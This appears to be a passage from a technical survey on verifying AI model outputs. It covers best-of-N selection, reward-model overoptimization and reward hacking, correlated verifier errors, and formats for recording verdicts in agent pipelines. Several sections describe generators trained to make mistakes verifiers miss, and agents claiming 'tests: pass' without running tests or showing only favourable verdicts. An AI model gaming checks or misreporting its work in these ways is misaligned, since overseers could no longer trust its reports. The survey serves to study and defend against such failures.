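The system should stop after two attempts if the penalty is 1, and should not try at all if it is 10. In the model, the 84% precision measured on first attempts is also too optimistic a limit for resampling. If the system tried every task until something passed, only 72% of its programs would be correct, because the limit applies to each task separately and resampling eventually returns an answer to every hard task as well.

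Strict checking also loses correct answers when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on coding agents, 32.5% of single attempts fixed the issue. A verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed to 25.1% because it rejected some correct patches and nothing replaced them. This comparison counts a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad. If a wrong patch does more harm than no patch, the verifier may still be worth using.

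### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest score instead of the first one that passes. Iyengar shows that as N grows, accuracy approaches the precision at the very top of the verifier's score range. That precision can be higher or lower than the average among accepted outputs. A score that combined many weak verifiers picked a correct answer for 86% to 93% of MATH500 problems, compared with about 81% when language models judged the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same score reached only about 43%, less than a single call to a judge achieved.

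Picking the highest score also favours candidates whose scores are too high. A score reflects both the quality of the output and the verifier's error, and the top candidate usually has some of each in its favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for the simplest case, where the error is independent of quality and both follow normal distributions. If x is the score, measured from the average, the expected quality above average is

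x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If output quality and verifier error have equal variances, on average half of the top candidate's lead over the mean score is error. With both standard deviations at 1, the best of 10 scores is on average 2.2 above the mean, so the verifier overrates that output by about 1.1. The best of 100 scores is on average 3.5 above the mean, and the verifier overrates that output by about 1.8.

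A verifier can be well calibrated over all outputs but poorly calibrated on the ones a system selects. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore also computes the ECE and Brier score on the best-of-N answers alone.

In the simple model, quality keeps rising with N, just more slowly than the score. In practice it can fall. Gao and colleagues had a large reward model, which they called the gold model, stand in for human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they selected outputs with a small model, the gold score first rose and then declined. They measured the amount of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected outputs' distribution lies from the generator's own. The gold score's gain followed the curve

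gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. They chose this curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The likely reason for a decline is that a larger search reaches unusual outputs, on which the reward model's errors are much bigger.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern on problems with known answers. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. They reduced the decline by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then lowered the score of any response for which the network predicted poorly, because that response was probably unusual. With this change, accuracy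 peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

However, ranking by typicality alone reached 80.3% at N = 512. On a set of varied reasoning tasks it reached 22.1%, twice as much as combining typicality with the reward model's score. The reward model was evidently a poor judge of these answers, and a better one might support more samples. The MATH500 results are also suspiciously low. No method exceeded 14%, although Park and colleagues had measured 22.6% for a single attempt by a smaller Llama model.

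The amount of training data partly determines how much selection a verifier can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The best gain from selection grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Doubling √(log M) means raising M to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The exact formula is uncertain, because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but under either formula the returns from more data diminish steeply.

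More selection isn't always harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which quality keeps rising as selection increases, and others in which it falls from the start. One possible safeguard is to choose at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models and found a modest benefit, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

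### Training against a verifier

Training can apply much more pressure than sampling. Best-of-N can only pick from what the generator already writes, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples increases d by only 30%. Training changes the generator, and each update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its starting point than best-of-N did. At the same reward-model score, though, the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores, so training is more dangerous mainly because it can push the reward-model score further.

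Agrawal and colleagues compared models trained only on a PRM's scores with models trained on checked answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 31% accuracy on GSM8K when trained on PRM scores and 71% when trained on checked answers. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one point.

A second PRM, which had played no part in training, also scored the small model's solutions to hard problems. On average, the training PRM gave them 0.51 and the second PRM gave them 0.03. For a model trained with VeriGate, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14. The two models solved about equally few of these problems, so the training PRM's much higher score for the first model reflected that PRM's biases. A large gap between the training verifier's scores and an independent verifier's is a useful warning sign, although the independent verifier can also be wrong.

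Training also makes earlier measurements of a verifier out of date. Suppose the verifier again starts out accepting 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, with a base rate of 60%. Training then leaves the base rate unchanged but teaches the generator to make mistakes that the verifier misses, and the false-accept rate rises to 60%. The pass rate climbs from 62% to 78%, which looks like progress, but precision falls from 87% to 69%. Detecting the change would require fresh labels that don't come from the verifier.

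*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that generators or their users can also tailor outputs to fool learned verifiers. Error rates measured on ordinary mistakes don't apply to these outputs.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

If a verifier gives scores, a developer can set a target error rate for accepted outputs and look for a cutoff that meets it. The system accepts outputs that score at or above the cutoff and abstains on the rest. The lowest cutoff at which the observed error rate meets the target may have met it by luck.

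Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a method that allows for luck. Suppose a developer has 500 labelled outputs and wants at most 10% of accepted outputs to be wrong, with 90% confidence. Starting from the highest cutoff, the developer counts the accepted outputs and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, as for false accepts in a small test but at 90% confidence. The developer then tries lower cutoffs and stops as soon as the limit exceeds the target:

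| Cutoff | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.80 | 250 | 17 | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 320 | 27 | 8.4% | 10.8% |

The right cutoff is 0.80, at which the system accepts half of the outputs. At 0.70 the observed error rate is still below 10%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that the true rate is. Trying several cutoffs does not weaken the guarantee, because the order is fixed in advance. The developer could end up with a cutoff whose true error rate is above 10% only if the first such cutoff in that order passed the test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The highest cutoff must accept at least 22 outputs, because with fewer, even zero errors would not bring the upper limit on the error rate below 10%.

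Jung and colleagues applied this to language models that judge which of two summaries people would prefer. They used 500 labelled pairs to choose the cutoffs, aimed for 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Rule | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
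| GPT-4 with the lowest cutoff whose observed error is below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cutoffs chosen with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last rule met the target about 90% of the time, in line with its confidence level, and judged only slightly fewer pairs than the rule based on observed error. It also used weaker, cheaper models first and sent a pair to a stronger model only when their confidence was low.

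The method works with any confidence score, but a poor score leads to more abstentions. Jung and colleagues therefore improved the confidence estimates by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the probabilities. On another dataset, this reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. The judges are old models, but the statistical method doesn't depend on them. The guarantee covers only agreement with the annotators, so if most people prefer a fluent but inaccurate summary, a judge that agrees with them counts as right.

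### When an agent pipeline breaks the guarantee

These guarantees assume that the labelled outputs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no pattern would reveal which were which. Jung and colleagues' proof assumes slightly more, that all the data are independent draws from the same distribution. They also tested a mild violation by choosing cutoffs on chatbot responses from one group of models and applying them to responses from other models. The target was still met in more than 90% of splits. However, the requests came from the same platform and the judges were the same, so larger changes could cause the target to be missed more often.

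Agent pipelines break the assumption when the model, prompt, tools or mix of tasks changes. Even with a fixed mix, the guarantee covers only the average across tasks. Of the 17 errors among the 250 outputs accepted at 0.80, 4 could come from 200 easy tasks and 13 from 50 hard ones. A team that later sent the system only hard tasks would then get an error rate of 26% instead of 6.8%.

Retries break the assumption even if the model and the tasks stay the same. In the model of Llama 3.1 8B, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one that passes on the third attempt is correct only 42% of the time. A cutoff chosen on first attempts therefore offers no guarantee for third attempts. Best-of-N causes a similar problem because the highest-scoring of 64 candidates is not a typical output. An agent that revises its work after reading the verifier's objections may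 fix only the errors the verifier noticed.

Labelled steps from the same run can share a mistake, just as repeated attempts at one task can. An upper limit calculated from 500 steps would be much too low if the steps came from only 20 runs and an early misreading affected the rest of each run.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by running the whole pipeline, including retries and selection, and labeling only the outputs that reach the final decision, with one output per task. Separate cutoffs for easy and hard tasks also prevent good results on one group from hiding bad results on the other, but each group then needs enough labels of its own.

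## Errors that generator and verifier share

A developer who wants fewer false accepts can add a second verifier and deliver only the outputs that both accept. If each verifier accepts 30% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 9%. If they always make the same mistakes, both accept 30% and the second check achieves nothing. For two verifiers with the same false-accept rate f, and a correlation ρ between their verdicts on wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs that both accept is

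f² + ρf(1 − f)

With f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, this is 15.3%.

A verifier's mistakes can also coincide with the generator's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the chance that a generator makes an error and the verifier misses it as

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the verifier tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the generator tends to make them. Suppose the generator's error rate and the verifier's miss rate are both 5% on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, with equally many of each. Both rates average 20%, so a developer who assumed independence would expect errors to get through on 4% of tasks, but they actually get through on 6.25%. This gap requires only that the same tasks are hard for both models. Shared training data or a shared base model can make the covariance larger.

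### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests, then ran on a million more.

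Even the least reliable program passed 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. Students who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results once the computer rounds the numbers. Others handled only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line.

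Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests failed together on 429 of a million tests, when 115 such failures were expected. Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

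Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. However, one very bad program accounted for over half of the individual failures, and a vote easily removes a lone bad program. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio, so voting removed the individual mistakes but did little to remove the shared one. Choosing the right agent would have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed any tests.

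This experiment used only one specification, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 224 problems and 12 models. According to Ghanem, it also found that models failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that a vote among five models gave less than half the improvement that independent models would have given.

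### Models that check their own answers

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models on nine datasets, ranging from Sudoku and mathematics to social science. They define verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy.

The main comparison used the 21 models that were trained beyond basic text prediction. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked models from its own family, and largest when it checked other families. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

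Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a model tends to accept solutions that resemble its own. They found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were closer in content to the verifiers' own. The other is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

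But verifier gain also depends on how often the generator is already right, so it isn't a clean measure of shared errors. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a gain of 27 points if the generator is right 60% of the time, but only 8 points if it is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, while many models in other families are weaker, so checking other families would show some advantage even if models shared no errors.

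The false-accept rates are better evidence. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Even this could partly be because strong generators make subtler mistakes. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to several verifiers, including the model that wrote them.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran that test with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When each model checked its own answers in a fresh context, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. All six models then judged 20,394 wrong answers from the whole group, without knowing which model had written each. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were overall and how convincing each generator's mistakes were.

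After these adjustments, every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than comparable errors by other models. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a verifier accepts half of the other models' errors, those ratios correspond to accepting 70% and 90% of its own.

Part of this may be a general preference among models for their own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models favoured their own wrong answers by about 18 percentage points and their own right answers by about 10. The extra preference for wrong answers came from three of the six models and was close to zero or negative in the others. Jin and colleagues don't identify the cause, which could be a shared blind spot or a familiar style. The remedy depends on which it is, since rewriting answers in a neutral style might remove a preference for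 style but wouldn't help a model see something it had overlooked in the image.

These false accepts can also make later answers worse. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### How much each further check adds

Some systems run the same verifier many times. DeepSeek's proof-writing system, for example, tried to revise each proof until it passed 64 checks by one model. If the checks were independent, an error would have almost no chance of passing all 64.

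Suppose a system delivers an output only if k checks all accept it. Each check accepts every correct output and a share f of wrong ones. If the checks' mistakes are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 1/f. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, therefore rise by the same amount each time:

log-odds after k checks = initial log-odds + k · ln(1/f)

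With a base rate of 0.5, the initial log-odds are 0. If f = 0.3, each check adds 1.20, so five checks give 6.02. That corresponds to odds of about 412 to 1, or a precision of 99.8%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when some errors are easier to miss than others. Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong output. It might be 0.05 for an arithmetic slip and 0.95 for a subtle misreading of the task. That output passes k checks with probability α^k, so the share of all wrong outputs that pass is the average of α^k, written m_k. If b is the base rate, then

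log-odds after k checks = initial log-odds − ln m_k

precision after k checks = b / (b + (1 − b)m_k)

If α is the same for every error, m_k equals f^k, as in the first formula. If α varies, each check removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors left for later checks tend to be harder to catch.

If 20 of 100 wrong outputs pass every time and the other 80 each pass one time in eight, the first check accepts the 20 and, on average, 10 of the 80, a false-accept rate of 30%. The second check accepts about 21 of those 30, or 71%, and the third accepts about 95% of the outputs that reach it. The rate rises with the same verifier because the earlier checks have already removed almost all the errors it can catch.

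Han's main example spreads α smoothly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.3. It is spread widely enough that two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. With a base rate of 0.5, the formulas give:

| Checks passed | False-accept rate of the last check | Precision if checks were independent | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
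| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

A developer who assumed the checks were independent would expect about 1 in 400 delivered outputs to be wrong after five checks, but the real figure is about 1 in 21. Testing a single check would not reveal the problem, because the two calculations give the same result for one check.

Precision in this example still approaches 100%, though slowly. With a true blind spot it can't. If a share s of the generator's errors passes every check, m_k never falls below s, and the highest possible precision is

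b / (b + (1 − b)s)

If 50% of outputs are correct, a blind spot that covers 20% of errors limits precision to 83%. Reducing the blind spot to 10% of errors raises the limit to 91%, but with that same blind spot, the limit falls to 53% if 10% of outputs are correct.

More checks can even lower precision if the verifier sometimes rejects correct outputs. Suppose we add 100 correct outputs to the 100 wrong ones above, and each correct output passes a check 90% of the time. Precision is 75% after one check and 79% after two. After that, each check removes a tenth of the remaining correct outputs and hardly any of the wrong ones, so precision falls to 75% after five checks and 64% after ten. In Han's version, where both kinds of output vary in how easily they pass, precision peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. Another check raises precision only if the remaining correct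 outputs are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones.

When a system replaces every rejected output with a new attempt, false rejections require extra attempts and also change the proportion of correct outputs among those that pass. Han treats false rejections as harmless to precision in such systems, but that holds only if the verifier rarely rejects correct outputs, or at least rejects them no more often than it rejects the remaining errors.

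The theory's main assumption is that every check has the same chance α of accepting a given wrong output, and that the verdicts are otherwise independent. This suits repeated random samples from one verifier, but it fits less well when the checks come from different models, which miss different errors. Han tested the method only on synthetic data that followed the theory's assumptions, so the 95.3% is a calculation, not a measurement of any real verifier.

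A developer can estimate the correlation for a real verifier by collecting the generator's own wrong outputs and getting two verdicts on each. Finding a blind spot takes many more verdicts per output. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per output could hardly distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, while fifty could.

A similar correlation appears when one verifier judges several answers to the same question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined automatic answer checkers on nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model. The checkers' errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts were worth about as much as 1.7 independent ones. One likely reason is that all eight answers tend to share a form, such as a fraction, that the checker can't parse, though the difficulty of the questions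 may also contribute. During training, averaging over the group therefore cancels much less of the checker's error than the group's size suggests.

### A fresh context or a different model

If related models share errors, a verifier from another company should help most. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April tested this on software, and registered their two main hypotheses before the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests for them. Two separate verifiers, the same model in a fresh context and GPT-5.5, then wrote further tests. Sion and April ran all the tests on versions of the services that each contained one of 46 planted faults, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

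The fresh-context verifier's tests caught 95.4% of the faults, while the builder's own tests and GPT-5.5's each caught 85.1%. The fresh-context verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on 1, and it did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 and worse on none.

The builder mostly missed faults because it hadn't written tests for them. For example, the payment service uses a key to ensure that a retried payment doesn't charge the customer twice. The builder correctly tied this key to the user but never tested this. A planted fault tied the key to the login session instead. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one, while the fresh-context verifier caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

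This study measured something different from the experiments of Lu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, which may explain why its findings seem to contradict theirs. The builder delivered only correct programs, so all the faults came from the experimenters or from other models. The study could therefore show whether a verifier covers more cases than the builder did, but not whether it would accept the builder's own mistakes. The verifiers also reached their verdicts differently. The medical models judged answers by reading them, so a preference for familiar answers could affect their verdicts. When a test runs a program, the result does not depend on who wrote the program, although the test's author can still misunderstand the requirement.

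The comparison between providers is also weak evidence about providers in general. It involved only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task or done less work on it, since it used a little over half as many tokens. The same-model verifier also caught nearly everything, which left little else to find. Both models missed one of the 15 faults in the loans service in every run, which looks like a shared blind spot.

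The benefit of a fresh context is also uncertain because so few faults were informative. Seven of the 11 faults that favoured a fresh context came from the booking service, and it made no difference on the loans service. At most, the results suggest that a verifier with a fresh context can find gaps in a builder's tests, and that one from a different provider may not find more. Testing whether a different model catches more of a builder's real mistakes would require a builder that makes real mistakes and verifiers of similar ability.

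### Making a verifier's mistakes less like the generator's

**Withholding information.** Sion and April had their verifiers write a first set of tests from the specification before seeing the program, so they couldn't adopt the builder's reading of the task from its code. These tests were then frozen, and the verifiers read the code and added a second set. Of the same-model verifier's 220 detections, 27 came only from the first set, 7 only from the second and 186 from both. The builder receives the inputs that made its program fail but not the tests themselves, so it can't write code just to satisfy them.

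Withholding the answer helped much less with medical images. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79% of cases. The model was misreading the image in the same way each time.

**Different evidence.** The same team got better results by changing what the model looks for. In their MirageCheck method, the model answers the question again, and any difference between the two answers becomes a narrow question about the image. If one answer places a mass on the left and the other on the right, the new question might be which side it is on. In a fresh call, the model answers this question from the image without seeing either earlier answer. In a final call, it decides which of the two answers that observation supports. The average false-accept rate was 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best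 competing method. MirageCheck is still far from reliable. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The evidence has to bear on the exact point in doubt. In another test, models checked claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of attempts with no help, 57% when given the coordinate that settles the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was equally accurate but irrelevant.

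Executable checks such as tests, type checkers and proof checkers don't depend on what looks right to a language model. But when a model writes the tests, it can build its misunderstandings into the expected results. For example, a verifier that made the circle mistake in Ron's experiment would write tests that expect the wrong circle.

More tests also create more chances to reject good work. In Sion and April's study, under 1% of the same-model verifier's tests were truly wrong, but a rule that blocked a program after any failed test would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. It would have been 14 of 15 before the team fixed an error in the software that ran the tests. The builder had spotted that error when it refused to change its code in response to the false alarms.

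A less accurate verifier can be a better choice for a second check if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong outputs, and its mistakes on two calls have a correlation of 0.3. Both calls will accept 15.3% of wrong outputs. If the second call instead goes to an independent verifier that accepts 40% of wrong outputs, both verifiers will accept only 12%.

A verifier from a different company may still share the generator's errors, because companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem cites a study in which nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs and made broadly the same security mistakes. Han cites another in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Developers should therefore choose a second verifier by testing candidates on actual errors from their generator that the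 first verifier accepted. A verifier that catches many of these errors is useful even if it comes from the same company.

None of these measures corrects a wrong or incomplete specification, because every verifier works from that specification. Sion and April propose a document called a Verification Contract, which a person approves before any code exists. For each requirement, it lists specific guarantees, the evidence needed for each guarantee, and any questions the specification leaves open. In their example, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The guarantees include that the service rejects an expired login, and the required evidence includes a test with many random document identifiers.

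The experiment didn't test such contracts, since the verifiers worked directly from the specifications, but it does show why the open questions need a person's attention. Verifiers that started from the specification reported at least one ambiguity in 91% of runs, including some that the authors had left in on purpose. But none of them identified the open question in the authors' example contract, which is whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

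## Recording a verdict so that later steps can reuse it

A thorough check is often too slow to repeat. Agent-as-a-Verifier, for example, takes tens of minutes to certify one run. Pipelines therefore store verdicts for later steps to reuse. The simplest record is a line of text.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, give a schematic example of how this goes wrong. A coding agent finishes a task and writes a status message. The next component accepts the work if the message contains the text "tests: pass". It doesn't run any tests or look for evidence that the agent ran them, so the agent may have written the line without running any. A literal text search would even accept the message "I could not confirm tests: pass".

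In another of the paper's examples, a program treats a task as complete when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the agent has confirmed completion twice. A task could meet all three conditions even if its code doesn't compile. If a person then approves the work because the automated checks look fine, the audit log shows the same approval as it would after a careful review. The paper doesn't measure how common such designs are.

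In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), Romanchuk and Bondar trace part of the problem to how agent software treats tools. Common frameworks file every tool's output as an observation. If a tool asks a language model how risky a task is, the answer "High risk" gets the same standing as a database entry. Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling each tool as an observer, which reads the state of the world; a computation, which transforms observations by fixed rules; or a generator, which produces new statements. A generator's output would never count as an observation.

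The labels are useful, but they don't show how much to trust a result. An observer can read a file or database that the agent wrote, while a language model's verdict can be good evidence if someone has measured its errors. A later step therefore needs a record of what kind of check took place and how often that check is wrong.

### A precedent from software supply chains

Software companies face a similar problem when they install a package that someone else built. They may want to know whether the package and every component inside it came from the official source code and a secure build service. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security specifications, defines a record called a Verification Summary Attestation, or VSA, in which a named verifier states that a particular file met a particular policy. Anyone who trusts the verifier can rely on the statement without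 repeating the check or seeing the documents behind it, so the producer can keep the details of its build process confidential.

| VSA field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Subject | The file's name and hash |
| Record type | The format and its major version |
| Verifier | The verifier's identity and, optionally, the versions of its tools |
| Time | When the check took place (optional since version 1.1) |
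| Resource | The package or location that the file belongs to |
| Policy | A link to the requirements, preferably with a hash |
| Input attestations | The documents the verifier used, each with a hash (optional) |
| Result | Passed or failed |
| Verified levels | The security levels the file reached |
| Dependency levels | How many of its components reached each level (optional) |
| SLSA version | The version of the specification the verifier applied (optional) |

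A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, so the hash ties the verdict to one exact version.

Before relying on a VSA, a consumer has to check seven things:

1. The signature matches a key the consumer already trusts.
2. The hash matches the file.
3. The record type is the expected one.
4. The key belongs to the named verifier.
5. The resource is the one the consumer wants to use the file for.
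6. The result is "passed".
7. The security level is high enough.

The fourth check matters because each key is trusted only for particular verifiers. GitHub can sign for its own build service, GitHub Actions, but not for Google Cloud Deploy. The text "tests: pass" gives a result but none of the information needed for the other six checks.

The format also distinguishes a missing answer from an answer of zero. An absent dependency field means the verifier reported nothing about the file's components, while an empty one means the file has none. Records of agents' work need the same distinction, because "found no unread files" does not mean the same thing as "did not look for unread files".

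VSAs have no "abstain" result and no fields for error rates or an expiry date, all of which a fallible verifier needs. The format probably omits error rates because it mostly summarises checks of documents against explicit rules.

### Who checks and who relies on the result

*RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, separates the parties more clearly. It covers how to decide whether to trust a remote device. An attester supplies evidence about itself, such as which software a laptop is running. A verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to let the laptop onto a network.

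The verifier and the relying party apply separate policies. For example, the verifier may find that a laptop is healthy, and the company relying on that verdict may still refuse the laptop because it belongs to someone else.

In an agent pipeline, the attester is the environment that holds the agent's files and logs, and the relying party is the next step. The IETF expects the part of a device that takes measurements to be isolated from the part it measures. Likewise, an agent shouldn't be able to edit the log that a verifier will use to judge it.

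A verifier can deliver its result in two basic ways. In the passport model, the attester receives the result and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier and gets the result back. The passport model makes reuse easy, but it lets the attester choose which results to show. An agent that submitted five versions of its work could show the one acceptance and leave out the four rejections. A later step that asks the verifier directly could learn about the rejections too.

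A relying party also has to decide how old a result may be. To check the age, it can use a signed timestamp if it trusts the clock. Otherwise it can send the verifier an unpredictable number to include in the signed result, which proves that the signing happened after the request. Or a separate service can send out a new identifier at regular intervals, so that results containing the latest one must be recent. None of these methods rules out a change immediately after the check. The evidence may also be much older than the signature, as when a verifier signs a verdict today about a log from last week.

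### Adapting the idea to agents

RAILS is a proposed protocol for deciding whether an agent did what someone engaged it to do, for example before releasing a payment. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, define a verifier as a function of the obligation O and the evidence E:

v(O, E) = (s, c, B, ℓ, r)

Here s is the verdict (pass, fail, abstain or disputed) and c is the verifier's confidence, from 0 to 1. B is the set of evidence items it relied on, ℓ is its estimate of any loss, and r is the verifier's role, such as receipt checker or human arbiter. Suppose an agent spends $40,000 on a machine part that has the wrong thread. A verifier might return "fail" with confidence 0.95, cite the specification and the delivery inspection, and estimate the loss at $40,000.

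RAILS also sorts evidence by its source. From weakest to strongest, the classes are:

- the agent's own report
- a report that the agent has signed
- a signed statement from an outside witness, or a signed receipt from a disinterested outside system
- an attestation from protected hardware or a similarly secure system
- a cryptographic proof

Witness statements and receipts share a line because RAILS doesn't rank one above the other. Each obligation has a minimum class, and a verifier's verdict counts only if every item it relied on meets that minimum. "Tests: pass" is in the lowest class, and the agent's signature would raise it by only one class.

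This rule would give verifiers a reason to ignore useful evidence. If the minimum is a receipt, a verdict that relies on a receipt alone counts, but one that also relies on a supporting witness statement does not, because a witness statement isn't at least as strong as a receipt in this ordering.

The protocol's main guarantee is that no financially significant settlement rests on evidence below the minimum. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out that this follows directly from the rules, provided verifiers truthfully report which evidence they used. The guarantee covers only where the evidence came from, so a verifier can still draw the wrong conclusion from an excellent receipt.

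*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a record that makes a stored decision easier to audit. The record contains an evaluation's claims, references to the evidence for each claim and the resulting decision to pass, review or block the agent. Anyone with the original evidence and the same version of the software can rebuild the record and compare hashes. In one demonstration, the decision in a copy of a record was changed from "block" to "pass". The software rejected the copy because the new decision didn't follow from the claims and the copy didn't match the rebuilt record.

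Bousetouane states that a successful rebuild doesn't show that the evidence came from a real run, that a panel of models would reach the same verdict again, or that a claim the system labels "proven" is true. Someone who invented a log could produce a record that matches it. The hash can reveal a change but can't establish who made the record, because signatures are still on the project's roadmap.

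A claim can be "proven" only if a program or a person decided it and it cites evidence of what the agent did. A unanimous panel of language models can send an agent for human review but can't block it automatically. This prevents an opinion from passing as an observation, but the label depends on the kind of verifier rather than its accuracy, so a careless script's finding can be "proven" while one from a model with a very low measured error rate stays "unproven". The record's treatment of missing results is more useful, because an undecided claim never counts as a pass and an evaluator failure doesn't count against the agent.

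Agents that control physical devices make it especially clear why verdicts go out of date. ADF-EA, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, developed at Huawei, gives each requirement one of four results: satisfied, unsatisfied, insufficient evidence or unknown. A satisfied requirement earns a certificate that identifies the operation, the attempt, the requirement, the time it applies to, the version of the rules and the evidence. The system keeps every certificate in a ledger L but uses only those that are still live:

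P = {c in L : c is live now}

Suppose a household robot opens a cabinet to put a cup inside, and a sensor certifies that the door is open. The door then swings shut. The certificate still correctly records that the robot opened the door, but it is no longer evidence that the door is open. The robot may open the door again, because the next action needs it open.

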